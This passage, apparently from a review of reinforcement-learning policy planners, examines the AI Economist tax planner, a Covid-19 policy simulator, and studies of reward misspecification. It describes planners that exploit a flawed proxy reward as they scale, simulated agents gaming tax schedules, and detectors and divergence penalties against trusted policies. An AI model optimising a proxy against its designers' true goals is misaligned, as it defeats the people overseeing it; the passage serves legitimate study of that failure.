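The other objective does include labour. It is an average of the citizens' utilities, with each citizen weighted in inverse proportion to their income. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, although a plain utilitarian objective would weight everyone equally.

The 2022 article is inconsistent about which income sets the weights. Its main text refers to income before tax, but the formula in its methods section uses C, the coins a citizen has accumulated after taxes and transfers. The 2020 preprint also defines the weights by coins held after tax. The formula is the better guide, and under it a transfer to a poor citizen raises their utility and lowers their weight at the same time.

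Because these weights shift with income, the planner's measure of welfare can fall when one person gains and nobody loses. In an invented example that ignores labour, two citizens have 1 coin and 10 coins. Their utilities are 0 and 6.35, and their weights are 10/11 and 1/11, so the score is 6.35/11, or 0.577. If the richer citizen's coins double to 20 while the poorer one still has 1, the richer citizen's utility rises to 11.74, but their weight falls to 1/21 and the score drops to 0.559. The example has no tax, so the result is the same whether the weights are based on income before or after tax.

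The score drops because the weight nearly halves while the utility does not quite double. With two citizens, the score peaks when one has about 11 times as many coins as the other, however many coins the poorer one has. With three equally poor citizens and one rich one, it peaks at a ratio of about 8. Beyond the peak, a planner could raise its score by destroying some of the rich citizen's money. If the designers fixed the weights in advance, a gain for one person could never lower the score, but the planner would keep favouring citizens who were no longer poor.

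Equality times productivity does not have this fault, because an extra coin for anyone either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. Both objectives still differ from what most people would call welfare. Equality times productivity ignores effort and how the richest fare, and the other objective can fall when someone gains and no one is harmed.

### Results against the baselines

Zheng and colleagues tested six versions of the world. In two, one with four citizens and one with ten, everyone could reach the whole map. In the other four, with ten citizens each, water cut the map in half and only one half had both wood and stone. They repeated each experiment five or ten times with different random numbers. In the two open worlds, the learned taxes beat the Saez taxes by the following margins.

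| Citizens | Utility weighted by inverse income | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 8% | more than 12% |
| 10 | more than 2% | 8.6% |

The planner also had the highest average score in every other world. All its leads were statistically significant except the one over the federal rates on equality times productivity in one of the divided worlds. On weighted utility, its lead over Saez shrank by about three quarters when the number of citizens rose from four to ten. These are too few population sizes to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the gains would persist in a country of millions.

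The percentages in the two columns are not comparable. Equality times productivity is measured in coins, so 12% more of it has a definite meaning. But utility has no natural zero, so adding the same amount to every citizen's utility would change the 8% figure without changing anyone's behaviour or which tax is best.

The comparison also slightly favours the planner, which was trained directly on the measure used to compare them, equality times productivity. The Saez formula is designed to maximise a weighted sum of utilities instead. It fits even that goal only loosely, because its weights are based on income before tax in a single year and, according to a footnote in the 2020 preprint, treat an extra coin as equally valuable to everyone.

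The ranking of the baselines changed with the objective. The Saez taxes always beat the federal rates on weighted utility, but the federal rates often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten citizens. However accurate the simulation was, an adviser could not say which of the two policies is better without knowing which definition of welfare to use.

The learned taxes differed from all the baselines. Federal rates rise with income, while the Saez rates mostly fall in this world. With four citizens in the open world, the planner on average set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on income from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The least skilled citizens earned 9% more from trading than under the baselines, and the most skilled citizen transferred 46% more to the others.

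With four citizens, the planner learned similar schedules for both objectives. With ten, the schedules diverged, and rates were lower overall under equality times productivity. In a world divided in half, the schedules also depended on where the two most skilled citizens lived. When they lived in the half that had both resources, the planner trained on equality times productivity taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84. When they lived in the other half, it did the reverse. Repeated runs in the same world produced similar schedules, so these differences are unlikely to be accidents of training. Zheng and colleagues say the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules, which would be a serious drawback for a real government that has to justify its taxes to taxpayers. They also warn that someone could use a future version to increase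 inequality and hide behind the AI system's results.

### Why the measured elasticity misled the formula

Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity for the Saez formula by training citizens under a range of flat taxes and measuring how total income varied with the share that citizens kept. Their estimate was about 0.87. But when they tried many values in the formula, welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3. An economist relying on the estimate would have set taxes well above the level that worked best.

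Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade. When the planner raises the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled citizen pays it, and responds by building less and buying less wood and stone. Prices and sales fall, and the two least skilled citizens lose income although their tax rates have not changed. The formula leaves out this loss because it assumes that each person's response affects only that person's income. An elasticity of 3 works better because it lowers the rates, which partly makes up for the omission, and not because it measures citizens' responses more accurately.

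The final results use the best elasticity for each world and each objective. This makes the baseline stronger than any real adviser could make it, because no government can try out dozens of values on its population. The 2020 version used elasticities estimated from the citizens' past behaviour, and the planner led by 16% on equality times productivity. That lead fell to 12% in the final version. The stronger baseline probably explains some of the fall, though the training and the citizens' starting positions also changed.

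### Citizens who shift income between years

Some citizens learned to reduce their taxes by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, which is impossible in their simulation because the planner observes all income.

An example with invented rates shows why it works. Suppose that the government takes 50% of a citizen's income up to 160 coins and 10% of anything above that. A citizen who earns 160 coins every year pays 80 a year, or 160 over two years. If they earn 20 coins in one year and 300 in the next, they pay 10 and then 94, or 104 on the same total income. If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay 32 over two years and the uneven earner 88. Gaming therefore saves tax only where rates fall as income rises. The citizens gamed both the Saez taxes and the learned ones, but Zheng and colleagues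 saw no gaming under the federal rates.

The planner could have stopped this by setting rates that never fall as income rises, but it kept the low rates on high incomes. The more the citizens gamed the learned taxes, the more revenue the government lost, though it still collected more than under any baseline. The loss was worth accepting for the planner because, under either objective, its reward depends on coins at the end of the run and not on whether people with the same lifetime income pay the same tax. Real taxpayers might well mind if a colleague who earned as much over ten years paid far less.

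### A trial with human participants

For the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The 2022 article does not report this experiment. In each session, a group of four participants played four five-minute games, one under each tax system, in random order. Each participant received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, at 6 cents per unit of utility. They earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

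The game was simpler than the simulation. Participants could not trade, because none of the trading screens the researchers tried was usable enough. Only building required labour. The screen also showed participants how many more houses they could profitably build that year, which made their choices more like those of a calculating simulated citizen. The tax was one fixed schedule, nicknamed "Camelback" for its shape, from a planner trained to maximise equality times productivity. Participants earned less than the simulated citizens, so the researchers divided the income limits of all the brackets by three but left the rest of the schedule unchanged.

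The first batch had 57 games and 58 participants, whose groups could change between games. The second had 68 games and 57 participants in fixed groups. The researchers excluded every game in which the four players together earned less than 1,000 coins, because this suggested connection trouble or a player not taking part. That removed 6 games from the first batch and 8 from the second.

In the first batch, the learned tax did about as well as the Saez taxes and the federal rates on equality times productivity, the objective it had been trained for, and significantly better than no tax. In the second, it scored significantly higher than all three baselines on utility weighted by inverse income. It is encouraging that a schedule learned entirely from simulated citizens worked at all with people, but it clearly beat Saez only on the objective it had not been trained for. Zheng and colleagues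 also report each measure for only one batch, so it is unclear whether the win would have appeared in both.

Excluding games with low earnings is also risky. Total earnings are one of the two factors in equality times productivity, and a tax that discouraged people from working would produce the low-earning games that the rule removes. The researchers do not break down the 14 excluded games by tax system.

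The lack of trade in the experiment matters more, because trade produced part of the learned tax's advantage over Saez in the simulation. There, the skilled builder bought more wood and stone from the others, which spread income before the government redistributed anything. The experiment could not test this effect. Its participants also did things the simulated citizens had not learned to do, such as blocking the way to resources and trapping one another in corners. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ban on trade partly caused this behaviour.

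### Testing the claim about the Lucas critique

Tax gaming is the best evidence for Zheng and colleagues' claim that their system avoids the Lucas critique. The citizens discovered it once the schedule made it profitable, although no one had programmed it. A model fitted to incomes under the federal rates would not have included this behaviour.

The same example shows the limits of the claim. A citizen has 50 possible actions: four moves, 44 kinds of offer to buy or sell, building a house, and doing nothing. Citizens could game the tax schedule because they only had to change when they worked. They cannot move abroad, train for a better job, retire or vote the government out. Rates that looked best in Gather-Trade-Build might look much worse if the most skilled citizen could leave, since that citizen pays for most of the transfers.

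How strongly the citizens respond within those 50 actions also depends on numbers the designers chose. In a simplified version of the model, with no map, trade or transfers, a citizen who balances coins against labour has an elasticity of income with respect to take-home share of (1 − η)/η. At the chosen η of 0.23 this is about 3.3, so a citizen who lost a tenth of their take-home share would earn 30% less. (This is also close to the elasticity of 3 that worked best in the Saez formula, though that may be a coincidence.) If η were 0.5, the elasticity would be 1 and the citizen would earn only 10% less. The full simulation dampens these responses, because materials are scarce and time is short, but a planner facing citizens with a higher η could probably tax them more heavily.

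Zheng and colleagues adjusted the labour costs, the skills and η until incomes under the federal rates roughly matched the American distribution of 2018. Matching incomes under one tax system does not determine how people would react to another. A society of very skilled people who dislike work could have the same incomes as a society of less skilled people who don't mind it, yet respond very differently to a tax increase. Lucas's objection therefore applies to parameters chosen this way too.

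Rawat calls the results "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking of taxes depends on the welfare function and on people responding only in the ways the model includes. Later tax simulators have far more citizens. The AI Economist team also went on to model pandemic policy in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021).

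## A pandemic government scored on a weighted sum of health and output

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, by Alexander Trott, Stephan Zheng and colleagues, studies Covid-19 policy in a simulation fitted to American data from 2020, whereas the AI Economist's tax planner learned in an invented economy. The planner here is a federal government that decides how much money to send to citizens, while state governments decide how far to restrict daily life. Each government tries to maximise a weighted sum of a health score and an economic score, so the weight on health determines how it trades lives against output.

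### States that restrict and a federal government that pays

The simulation has 51 agents that respond to the federal planner, representing the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Individual citizens make no decisions. Each agent chooses a stringency level from 1 to 10, which represents all its restrictions combined, and must keep a new level for at least 28 days. Every 90 days the planner sets a direct payment of between $0 and about $55 per person per day. The agents and the planner learn together, in stages like those of the tax study.

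Restrictions slow the spread of infection after 29 days, the delay at which the two were most strongly correlated in the data. They also raise unemployment, and each lost job costs the state about $321 of output a day. Two percent of infections end in death. Vaccinations begin on January 12, 2021.

With the restrictions that states actually imposed, the simulation accounted for 80% of the variation in unemployment in 2020 but only 39% of the variation in deaths. For the first four months of 2021, which the team had not used for fitting, the figures were 54% and 35%. In the model, infections never cross state lines, and restrictions work as well in their tenth month as in their first because people never tire of them.

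### What the index counts

Each government's welfare index is

F = αH + (1 − α)E

where H is the health score, E the economic score and α, between 0 and 1, the weight on health. H starts from the number of new deaths each day, with a minus sign. E starts from x, the day's output divided by normal output before the pandemic. With the settings that Trott and colleagues chose, their formula simplifies to 2 − 1/x. A fall in output from 100% to 90% of normal lowers this raw score by 0.11, and a further fall to 80% lowers it by another 0.14, so the same loss counts for more when output is already low.

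The team then rescaled both scores so that keeping everything open throughout gives H = 0 and E = 1, and the strictest possible closure gives H = 1 and E = 0.

Because of this rescaling, the same α can imply different dollar values for preventing a death in different states. Suppose full closure would cost each of two states $50 billion in output, but would prevent 10,000 deaths in the first and 2,000 in the second. At α = 0.5, each government values the full range of H as much as the full range of E. Ignoring the curve in the economic score, the first would give up $5 million of output to prevent a death, and the second $25 million.

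The weight can also decide which policy wins. The table compares three invented policies.

| Policy | H | E | F at α = 0.5 | F at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| Compromise | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.730 | 0.728 |
| Loose | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

The strict policy scores higher at α = 0.5 and the loose one at α = 0.4, with the ranking changing at about 0.45. The simulation is the same in both cases, as are the deaths and output each policy produces.

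The compromise comes second in both columns, and no value of α puts it first. Its scores lie just below the straight line between the other two policies, so one of those two always has a higher weighted sum. Yet the compromise beats the strict policy on output and the loose one on health, so a society that wanted to avoid a very bad result on either might well choose it. Liu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Empowering Epidemic Response*, a review of reinforcement learning for disease control, warn that planners rewarded with a plain weighted sum can miss valuable compromises like this one, especially if the designers choose the weights badly.

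### Inferring the weight from past policy

For each government, Trott and colleagues looked for the weight on health, α, that would make its real policy the best one available, rather than asking anyone how much health should count. Economists have done the same with taxes. *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimates the weights that would make the existing American tax schedule optimal.

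The calculation starts with the H and E that the simulation produces under the restrictions imposed between March and December 2020. The team assumed that the best achievable combinations lie on a curve, E = (1 − H)^k, which runs from the fully open policy to the fully closed one. They chose k so that the curve also passes through the real policy's scores. The steepness of the curve at that point is the amount of E a government must give up per unit of H gained, for small changes. A government that chooses that point must value the loss in E and the gain in H equally, so the steepness equals α/(1 − α).

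Suppose a state's real policy scored 0.75 on both H and E. The curve's steepness at that point is 0.62, which gives α = 0.38 and puts the economy ahead of health. But the mirror-image formula, H = (1 − E)^k, passes through the same three points with a steepness of 1.61 at the policy's score, which gives α = 0.62 and puts health first. The simulated outcomes fit both curves equally well.

The method also assumes that each government was trying to maximise this index and did so as well as possible. If a government blundered, the blunder changes the values inferred for it, sometimes in the wrong direction. A state with H = 0.6 and E = 0.8 gets an α of 0.33. If it had acted too late and ended with H = 0.4 and the same E, its α would be 0.37. It would appear to care more about health after letting more people die for no economic gain, because on the curve through its worse result, the same gain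 in health requires giving up more output. The study's main finding, that learned policies score higher than the real ones on these weights, is evidence that the real governments were not doing as well as possible.

Governors in March 2020 also lacked the rest of the year's data, which the simulation's designers had. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) point out in *What Do Policies Value?* that inferred weights can differ from policymakers' real ones if the policymakers had different beliefs about what a policy would do. Their method, which they applied to the Mexican anti-poverty programme PROGRESA, also assumes that any outcome they did not measure was either unaffected or not valued. The pandemic study needs a similar assumption. It would count a governor who reopened schools for the children's sake, or lifted restrictions to win votes, as caring about output.

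PROGRESA shows that a policy's apparent priorities can be misleading. The programme ranked Indigenous households higher for payments than others, which looks like favouritism, but these households also benefited much more from the money. When Björkegren and colleagues accounted for this, they found that the ranking implied, if anything, a lower weight on Indigenous households.

Inferred weights can also be unstable. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, inferred weights from American taxes between 1979 and 2010. After the tax reform of 1986, the weights implied far more concern for high earners than economists usually assume. Using the weights from before the reform instead tripled the estimated welfare loss from unequal growth. Lockwood and Weinzierl could not tell whether Americans' values differed from economists' assumptions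 or policy had failed to reflect those values.

Trott and colleagues concede that the exact objectives of real governments are very hard to know. They inferred the weights to make comparison with real policies easier, and say that future users should specify their priorities first. The inference is a reasonable way to set a baseline, since it means judging past governments by a weight chosen to suit what they did. It is much weaker as evidence of what those governments valued, and it cannot show what they should have valued.

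### Fewer deaths and much smaller payments

Measured with the inferred weights, federal welfare was 4.7% higher under the learned policies than under the real ones, and 33 of the 51 state-level agents also did better. The learned restrictions were stricter at the start of the pandemic and eased sooner. They led to considerably fewer deaths between March 2020 and April 2021 but higher average unemployment.

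The planner paid citizens only $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion under the real policy. This partly explains why the states gained less than the federal government, since a payment counts as extra output in the index of the state that receives it. The federal index also counts the payment, but it subtracts the cost of borrowing the money, which is at least as large as the payment. If borrowing a dollar costs $1.10, for example, each dollar paid out lowers the federal government's measure of output by 10 cents.

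The federal index depends on total output and total deaths, so who receives the money makes no difference to the score. A payment that lets an unemployed family keep its home adds nothing in itself. If the designers think relief from hardship matters, this is an ontological error in Pan and colleagues' terms. The $35 billion is therefore no evidence that the real payments were too generous. The simulation also leaves out most of the other aid. According to The Hamilton Project's *Recession Remedies Introduction* (2023), American households received expanded unemployment insurance and protection from eviction. Firms received over $1 trillion in subsidies and forgivable loans, and state and local governments received nearly $1 trillion in grants.

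The planner does have one reason to pay states: payments make them willing to restrict more. Suppose tighter rules would cut a state's output from 90% to 80% of normal, lowering its raw economic score by 0.14. If a federal payment adds 20% of normal output, the same rules take the state from 110% to 100%, and its score falls by only 0.09. A state that values the lives saved at 0.12 on this scale would therefore tighten its rules only if it received the payment.

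The size of the federal planner's payments depends on how heavily it weights health. When Trott and colleagues multiplied the federal government's ratio of health to economy, α/(1 − α), by four, average payments rose about 125-fold, from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion, which is seven times what the government really paid. A fourfold increase in the ratio is equivalent to moving α from 0.4 to 0.73. States responded with stricter rules, and their own welfare rose considerably because they received the money without paying to borrow it.

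In the earlier example, swapping one plausible curve for its mirror image changed the inferred ratio by a factor of 2.6. The inferred weight could therefore be uncertain enough to change the recommended payments drastically, though the study does not report payments for alternative curves.

The team also multiplied the states' ratios by four, and the learned policies again beat the real ones. The researchers acknowledge that this was to be expected, because the real restrictions were now judged on priorities that did not fit them.

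### Errors in the simulation and errors in the index

Trott and colleagues tested whether the learned policies depended on an exactly accurate simulation by changing two of its parameters after training. They varied the effect that restrictions had on transmission by up to 15% in either direction, and the effect on unemployment by up to 50%. The learned policies kept their lead in federal welfare under most combinations and lost it only when the changes were large.

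This is useful evidence, because the original estimates are bound to be somewhat wrong. But the test covers only errors in the size of two relationships, not errors in the model's structure, such as assuming that the public never tires of restrictions. It also does not test the index, since every run in the grid uses the same F, which includes only deaths and output. If citizens also care about schooling, loneliness or the freedom to visit a dying parent, a policy could pass the test in every cell and still leave them worse off.

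The learned rules are also simple enough for people to check by inspection. Each is a set of weights on observations such as infections and vaccinations. Most of the weights make sense, with more infections leading to tighter restrictions and more vaccinations to looser ones. But the rules also tend strongly to relax restrictions simply because time has passed. This could do harm in an epidemic that lasted longer than Covid-19's first waves, and the researchers suggest that a user might want to reduce the rules' reliance on the date.

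### Trying many weights

Trott and colleagues call their work "descriptive, not normative", meaning that it shows what follows from a given definition of welfare and does not recommend one. They say that anyone applying the method would need input from representative stakeholders, and that nobody should use these learned policies in the real world. They consider the ability to retrain the planner for many weights a strength, because it lets people see the consequences of their priorities before committing to them.

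*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) similarly calls choosing the weight "not easy and sometimes unrealistic", and proposes showing policymakers the likely results of several weights. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) says policymakers can change the reward freely, but also that the losses to society are hard to quantify. Even so, researchers often settle on one value. For example, the pandemic planner in *Neetyabhas* (2026) has a factor that balances sick people against households low on supplies, but the experiments keep it at 1.

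*A general framework for optimising cost-effectiveness of pandemic response* (Nguyen and Prokopenko, 2022) shows how much can be learned from varying the weight. Its planner, trained on outbreaks in a simulated Australian town, chooses how many people must comply with social distancing. The planner's reward depends on the price society will pay to prevent the loss of one year of healthy life. With compliance capped at 70% of people, it fell to about 5% by the end of the run at a price of $10,000 but stayed above 20% at $100,000. The price is still a human judgment, although Nguyen and Prokopenko write that reinforcement learning "eliminates subjectivity" in selecting interventions. Unlike α, the price at least has a unit that people can argue about.

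A planner can also learn a set of policies at once, each with a different trade-off. Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, trained one with separate scores for infections, deaths and economic disruption. When they prioritised the economy, the planner dropped all restrictions, and infections and deaths were several times higher. With this approach, designers don't have to fix a weight before training, and they can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. But someone still has to pick a policy from the set, and the set depends on how the designers measure each goal. Chen and Zilka's economic score is a simple formula based on closure and quarantine levels, and they did not calibrate it to real costs.

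Trying many weights is a good way to explore disagreements about the components already in the index, but it cannot help with a missing component, which has zero weight whatever weights the user tries.

It also creates an opportunity for abuse. Before releasing the pandemic study, Salesforce commissioned a human-rights assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* reports the consultancy's warning that a simulation has "a veneer of precision and objectivity", and that officials might keep adjusting the parameters until they got the result they wanted. Salesforce responded by requiring people to identify themselves and accept a code of conduct before they could get the code. It also left out of its public website any controls that would let visitors change the trade-offs.

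## A pandemic government whose reward leaves out political cost

Trott and colleagues could not check whether their pandemic index left out something important, because they used the same index to reward the planner and to judge it. Pan and colleagues instead trained a pandemic planner on a faulty proxy and scored its policy on a second reward, which they defined as the true one. In one version, the proxy left out the political cost of tightening restrictions when few people are ill. Larger planners did better on this proxy but worse on the true reward.

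### A simulated town with five stages of restriction

The experiment uses PandemicSimulator, which Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. Peter Stone, who proposed the project at Sony AI, recalls in *The challenge to create a Pandemic Simulator* that he had the idea at meetings of a Covid-19 modelling group in Austin, Texas. No existing model seemed detailed enough for a planner choosing among real governments' rules. Stone says nobody has tried the learned policies in the real world.

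The standard town has 1,000 people and hospital capacity for 10 critically ill patients. Each person has an age, a household and a daily routine, and moves hour by hour between home, work, school and shops, where infected people can pass on the virus. Restrictions come in five stages, from 0 to 4, which combine rules on distancing, masks, gatherings and closures. The planner can raise or lower the stage by one or keep it, and must judge the epidemic from hospital numbers and imperfect tests. Pan and colleagues based the population and the infection rates on data from Austin.

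The townspeople's behaviour is governed by fixed rules. Each has a set probability of breaking the restrictions in any given hour, so resentment of a lockdown never makes anyone less likely to obey. Political cost therefore has no effect on the simulated epidemic, and the planner can learn about it only through the reward.

### Underweighting health and omitting politics

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), who reuse the experiment in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, give the formula for the true reward. In slightly tidier notation, the reward for one step is

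−10C − 10P − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × (change of stage)

C is the share of the population in critical condition and s is the current stage. P is the political penalty, which applies only when the planner has just raised the stage. It depends on ρ, the share of people who were infected, critically ill or dead at the previous step. If ρ was 0.5% or more, P is zero. Below that level,

P = ((0.5% − ρ) / 0.5%)²

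so P is 1 if nobody was infected and 0.25 if ρ was 0.25%.

The political term has a very large weight. A step at the strictest stage lowers the reward by 0.1, as does a step with 1% of the population critically ill. Raising the stage once when nobody is infected lowers the reward by 10, as much as 100 steps at the strictest stage.

Pan and colleagues tested two faulty versions of this reward, one that gave health too little weight (misweighting) and one that left out the political cost, P (an ontological error). They trained neural networks of different sizes on each version and compared the results.

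Underweighting health did no measurable harm. This reward still falls with every critical case, and it still includes the full political penalty. But wrong weights aren't safe in general. In Pan and colleagues' road-traffic simulation, seven of ten policies trained on one misweighted reward were problematic.

When the reward left out political cost, small networks still scored reasonably well on the true reward, but beyond a certain network size the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a phase transition. For a later test, one of them labelled the trained pandemic policies as acceptable or problematic according to their true reward, averaged over 32 simulated epidemics of 200 steps each. Of the 13 policies with a clear label, six were problematic. The policy they chose as a trustworthy reference used a very small network, with two hidden layers of 16 units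 each.

Because the true reward falls abruptly, anyone who tests a small planner before scaling it up would find nothing wrong in any test below the threshold. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from past trends is not enough to ensure safety. They also point out that in a real pandemic the true reward may be observable only occasionally or never, so the fall might go unnoticed even after it happened.

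### Restricting early, before the public can see why

The larger planner raised restrictions much sooner than the smaller one, while intensive care was still fairly empty. Acting early kept both intensive-care use and the highest stage of restriction low. The larger planner did better on health and the economy, but it scored lower on the true reward because it tightened the rules when the public saw few signs of an epidemic.

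An invented example shows how the formula produces this result. One government raises the stage twice when 0.1% of people are infected, then spends 40 steps at stage 2. Over 100 steps, an average of 0.05% of the population is critically ill. Another government waits until 0.5% are infected and then needs 40 steps at stage 4, with an average of 0.3% critically ill. Both reopen afterwards. The table applies the formula to both, ignoring the few steps spent at intermediate stages.

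| Cost | Early government | Late government |
|---|---|---|
| Critical illness | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Restrictions | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Changes of stage | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Total without political cost** | **2.0** | **7.2** |
| Political cost | 12.8 | 0 |
| **Total with political cost** | **14.8** | **7.2** |

The government that acts early has fewer patients and milder restrictions, but it does about twice as badly on the true reward. A planner whose reward omits the 12.8-point political cost will choose to act early if it is capable enough to find that strategy.

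When Pan and colleagues gave the planner a more accurate picture of the epidemic by randomly testing a larger share of the population, the true reward tended to fall slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy. A likely explanation is that the extra tests helped the planner detect outbreaks before the public noticed them, when the political cost of tightening the rules is highest.

### Why a high correlation was no protection

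This kind of failure can occur even when the proxy is closely correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 simulated runs, once for a policy from the first 1% of training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower after training but still high. It was negative for only one proxy, the traffic planner's average speed, and not for the pandemic planner's proxy.

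These correlations compare runs of the same policy, which differ largely by luck. A bad outbreak lowers both rewards, so the two move together from run to run. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how the rewards would change if the planner switched to a different policy. In the example above, an unlucky year would probably lower both rewards for both governments, but the two rewards would still rank the governments differently.

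The study covers nine proxies in four simulations. With five of them, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the change was sudden. The researchers chose these proxies to study failures, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards would go wrong. The results do show that this kind of failure is not limited to the pandemic simulator.

### Does political cost belong in true welfare?

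Pan and colleagues call the larger planner misaligned because their definition of true welfare includes political cost. Many epidemiologists would praise a government that acted early and kept both hospital use and restrictions low. Trott and colleagues' learned policies also imposed restrictions earlier than real governments had, and this counted as a success on their index. Kompella and colleagues' original reward for this simulator also leaves out political cost, while penalising overfull hospitals, strict stages and frequent changes of stage.

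Whether the reward should include political cost depends partly on what the term means. If it means the mayor's risk of losing the next election, there is little reason to count it as a loss of welfare for everyone else. If it means citizens' anger at rules that seem unjustified, it is a harm to citizens and belongs in the index. If it means that unpopular rules make people less willing to obey later ones, that is a reason to make compliance in the simulation depend on trust. The planner would then learn about this harm through its effect on infections.

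The formula is a rough measure of any of these. It penalises tightening the rules but not keeping them tight, so a government that stays at stage 4 long after an outbreak has ended incurs no political cost. The dead also count towards the 0.5% threshold, so once an epidemic has killed that share of the population, the planner can raise restrictions without political cost for the rest of the run, even if nobody is still infected. The formula also treats one early tightening as equal to 100 days of the strictest lockdown, but nobody asked the people of Austin whether they agree.

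Later researchers have used these rewards differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the pandemic rewards with and without political cost as two legitimate goals that different people might hold. In the insulin simulation, researchers have swapped the proxy and the true reward. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who worries about money, so they made cost the true reward and health risk the proxy. Larger models prevented more episodes of low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made health the true reward and a measure that prioritises the cost of insulin the proxy. Both teams found that optimising the proxy led to worse results on the true reward.

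Some allowance for public consent seems right, but the experiment does not justify the weight of 10. The finding about capability holds either way. A stronger planner may sacrifice more of whatever the designers care about but leave out of the reward. But the experiment is not evidence that acting early in a pandemic is bad policy.

### Keeping the planner close to a trusted policy

Even if nobody can write down what the reward leaves out, designers can still be suspicious of behaviour that departs too far from a policy they trust. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad planners this way, by measuring how much each policy's action probabilities differed from those of the small trusted network at every step.

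In the pandemic simulation, averaging these differences over a run worked poorly. One detector that did this scored a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one 45% of the time, and another did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector based on the range of the differences over a run reached 88%, which makes sense if the harmful behaviour consists of a few early decisions that an average would dilute. But six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones give only 42 pairs to compare, and the same detector reached only 57% on one of the traffic tasks.

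Laidlaw and colleagues build the comparison into training by starting from a base policy, meaning one that already behaves tolerably. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earned. Designers can therefore have a sensible proxy that fails only when the planner reaches situations the base policy rarely or never meets.

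They prove a lower limit on the true gain over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √D) / r

Each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the planner and the base policy distribute their time over situations. It equals the planner's share of time in each situation divided by the base policy's share, averaged over the planner's time, minus 1.

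Suppose the base policy spends 10% of its time under strict rules with hardly anyone ill, and the planner spends 20%. If nothing else differs, D is 0.11. With a correlation of 0.8, the theorem guarantees a true gain once the proxy gain exceeds 0.2 standard deviations. If the base policy spends only 1% of its time in that situation and the planner still spends 20%, D rises to 3.65 and the proxy gain must exceed 1.15 standard deviations. The planner can still do new things, but the more unusual they are, the larger the proxy gain must be for the guarantee to apply.

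In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues reduce the proxy reward during training by a penalty for diverging from the base policy. A second neural network estimates the divergence by learning to distinguish the planner's behaviour from the base policy's. For the pandemic, the base policy is a network they trained to imitate a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that real governments had used. The proxy again left out political cost. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

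| What the planner maximised | True reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the base policy itself) | −12.26 |
| The proxy alone | −29.57 |
| The proxy, with a chi-squared penalty on unusual actions | −12.29 |
| The proxy, with a chi-squared penalty on unusual situations | −10.68 |
| The proxy, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty on unusual situations | −10.24 |
| The true reward | −2.65 |

(The Kullback–Leibler divergence is another measure of difference, which grows more slowly for very unusual situations.)

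The planner that maximised the proxy alone did far worse than the base policy, probably mostly because of political cost. The true reward is the proxy reward minus the political cost, so the planner trained on the true reward must have had a proxy score of at least −2.65. A planner that succeeded in maximising the proxy should have done at least as well, so political cost would account for about 27 of the 29.57 points it lost. If Laidlaw and colleagues used the formula above, each increase in the stage with few or no people infected adds at most 10 points of political cost, so the planner must have made at least three such increases.

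Penalising unusual actions prevented the disaster but brought no real improvement over the base policy. Small changes in a planner's daily actions can add up to a very different situation for the town. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty on unusual actions can guarantee an improvement. Penalising unusual situations worked better, but even the best result closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and the planner trained on the true reward.

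A real government would find it hard to match even that, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty weights by looking at the true reward, which the designers of a proxy lack. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty on situations, a weight of 0.012 gave a true reward of −10.60, but half that weight gave −58.08, far worse than no penalty. The chi-squared version was much less sensitive to the choice of weight. Over a hundredfold range, only the smallest weight tested had a median true reward below that of the base policy.

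The method also depends on how good the trusted policy is. A planner that stays close to what past governments did will avoid bizarre measures, but it will also tend to repeat their mistakes. That may be acceptable when the alternative is a loss on the scale of −29.57, but less so when past policy was bad.

### Learning the weights from imagined outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to fix the reward itself. Trott and colleagues had inferred the weight on health from what governments did. The newer method, EARS, instead uses judgments of which of two outcomes is better, without running the simulation.

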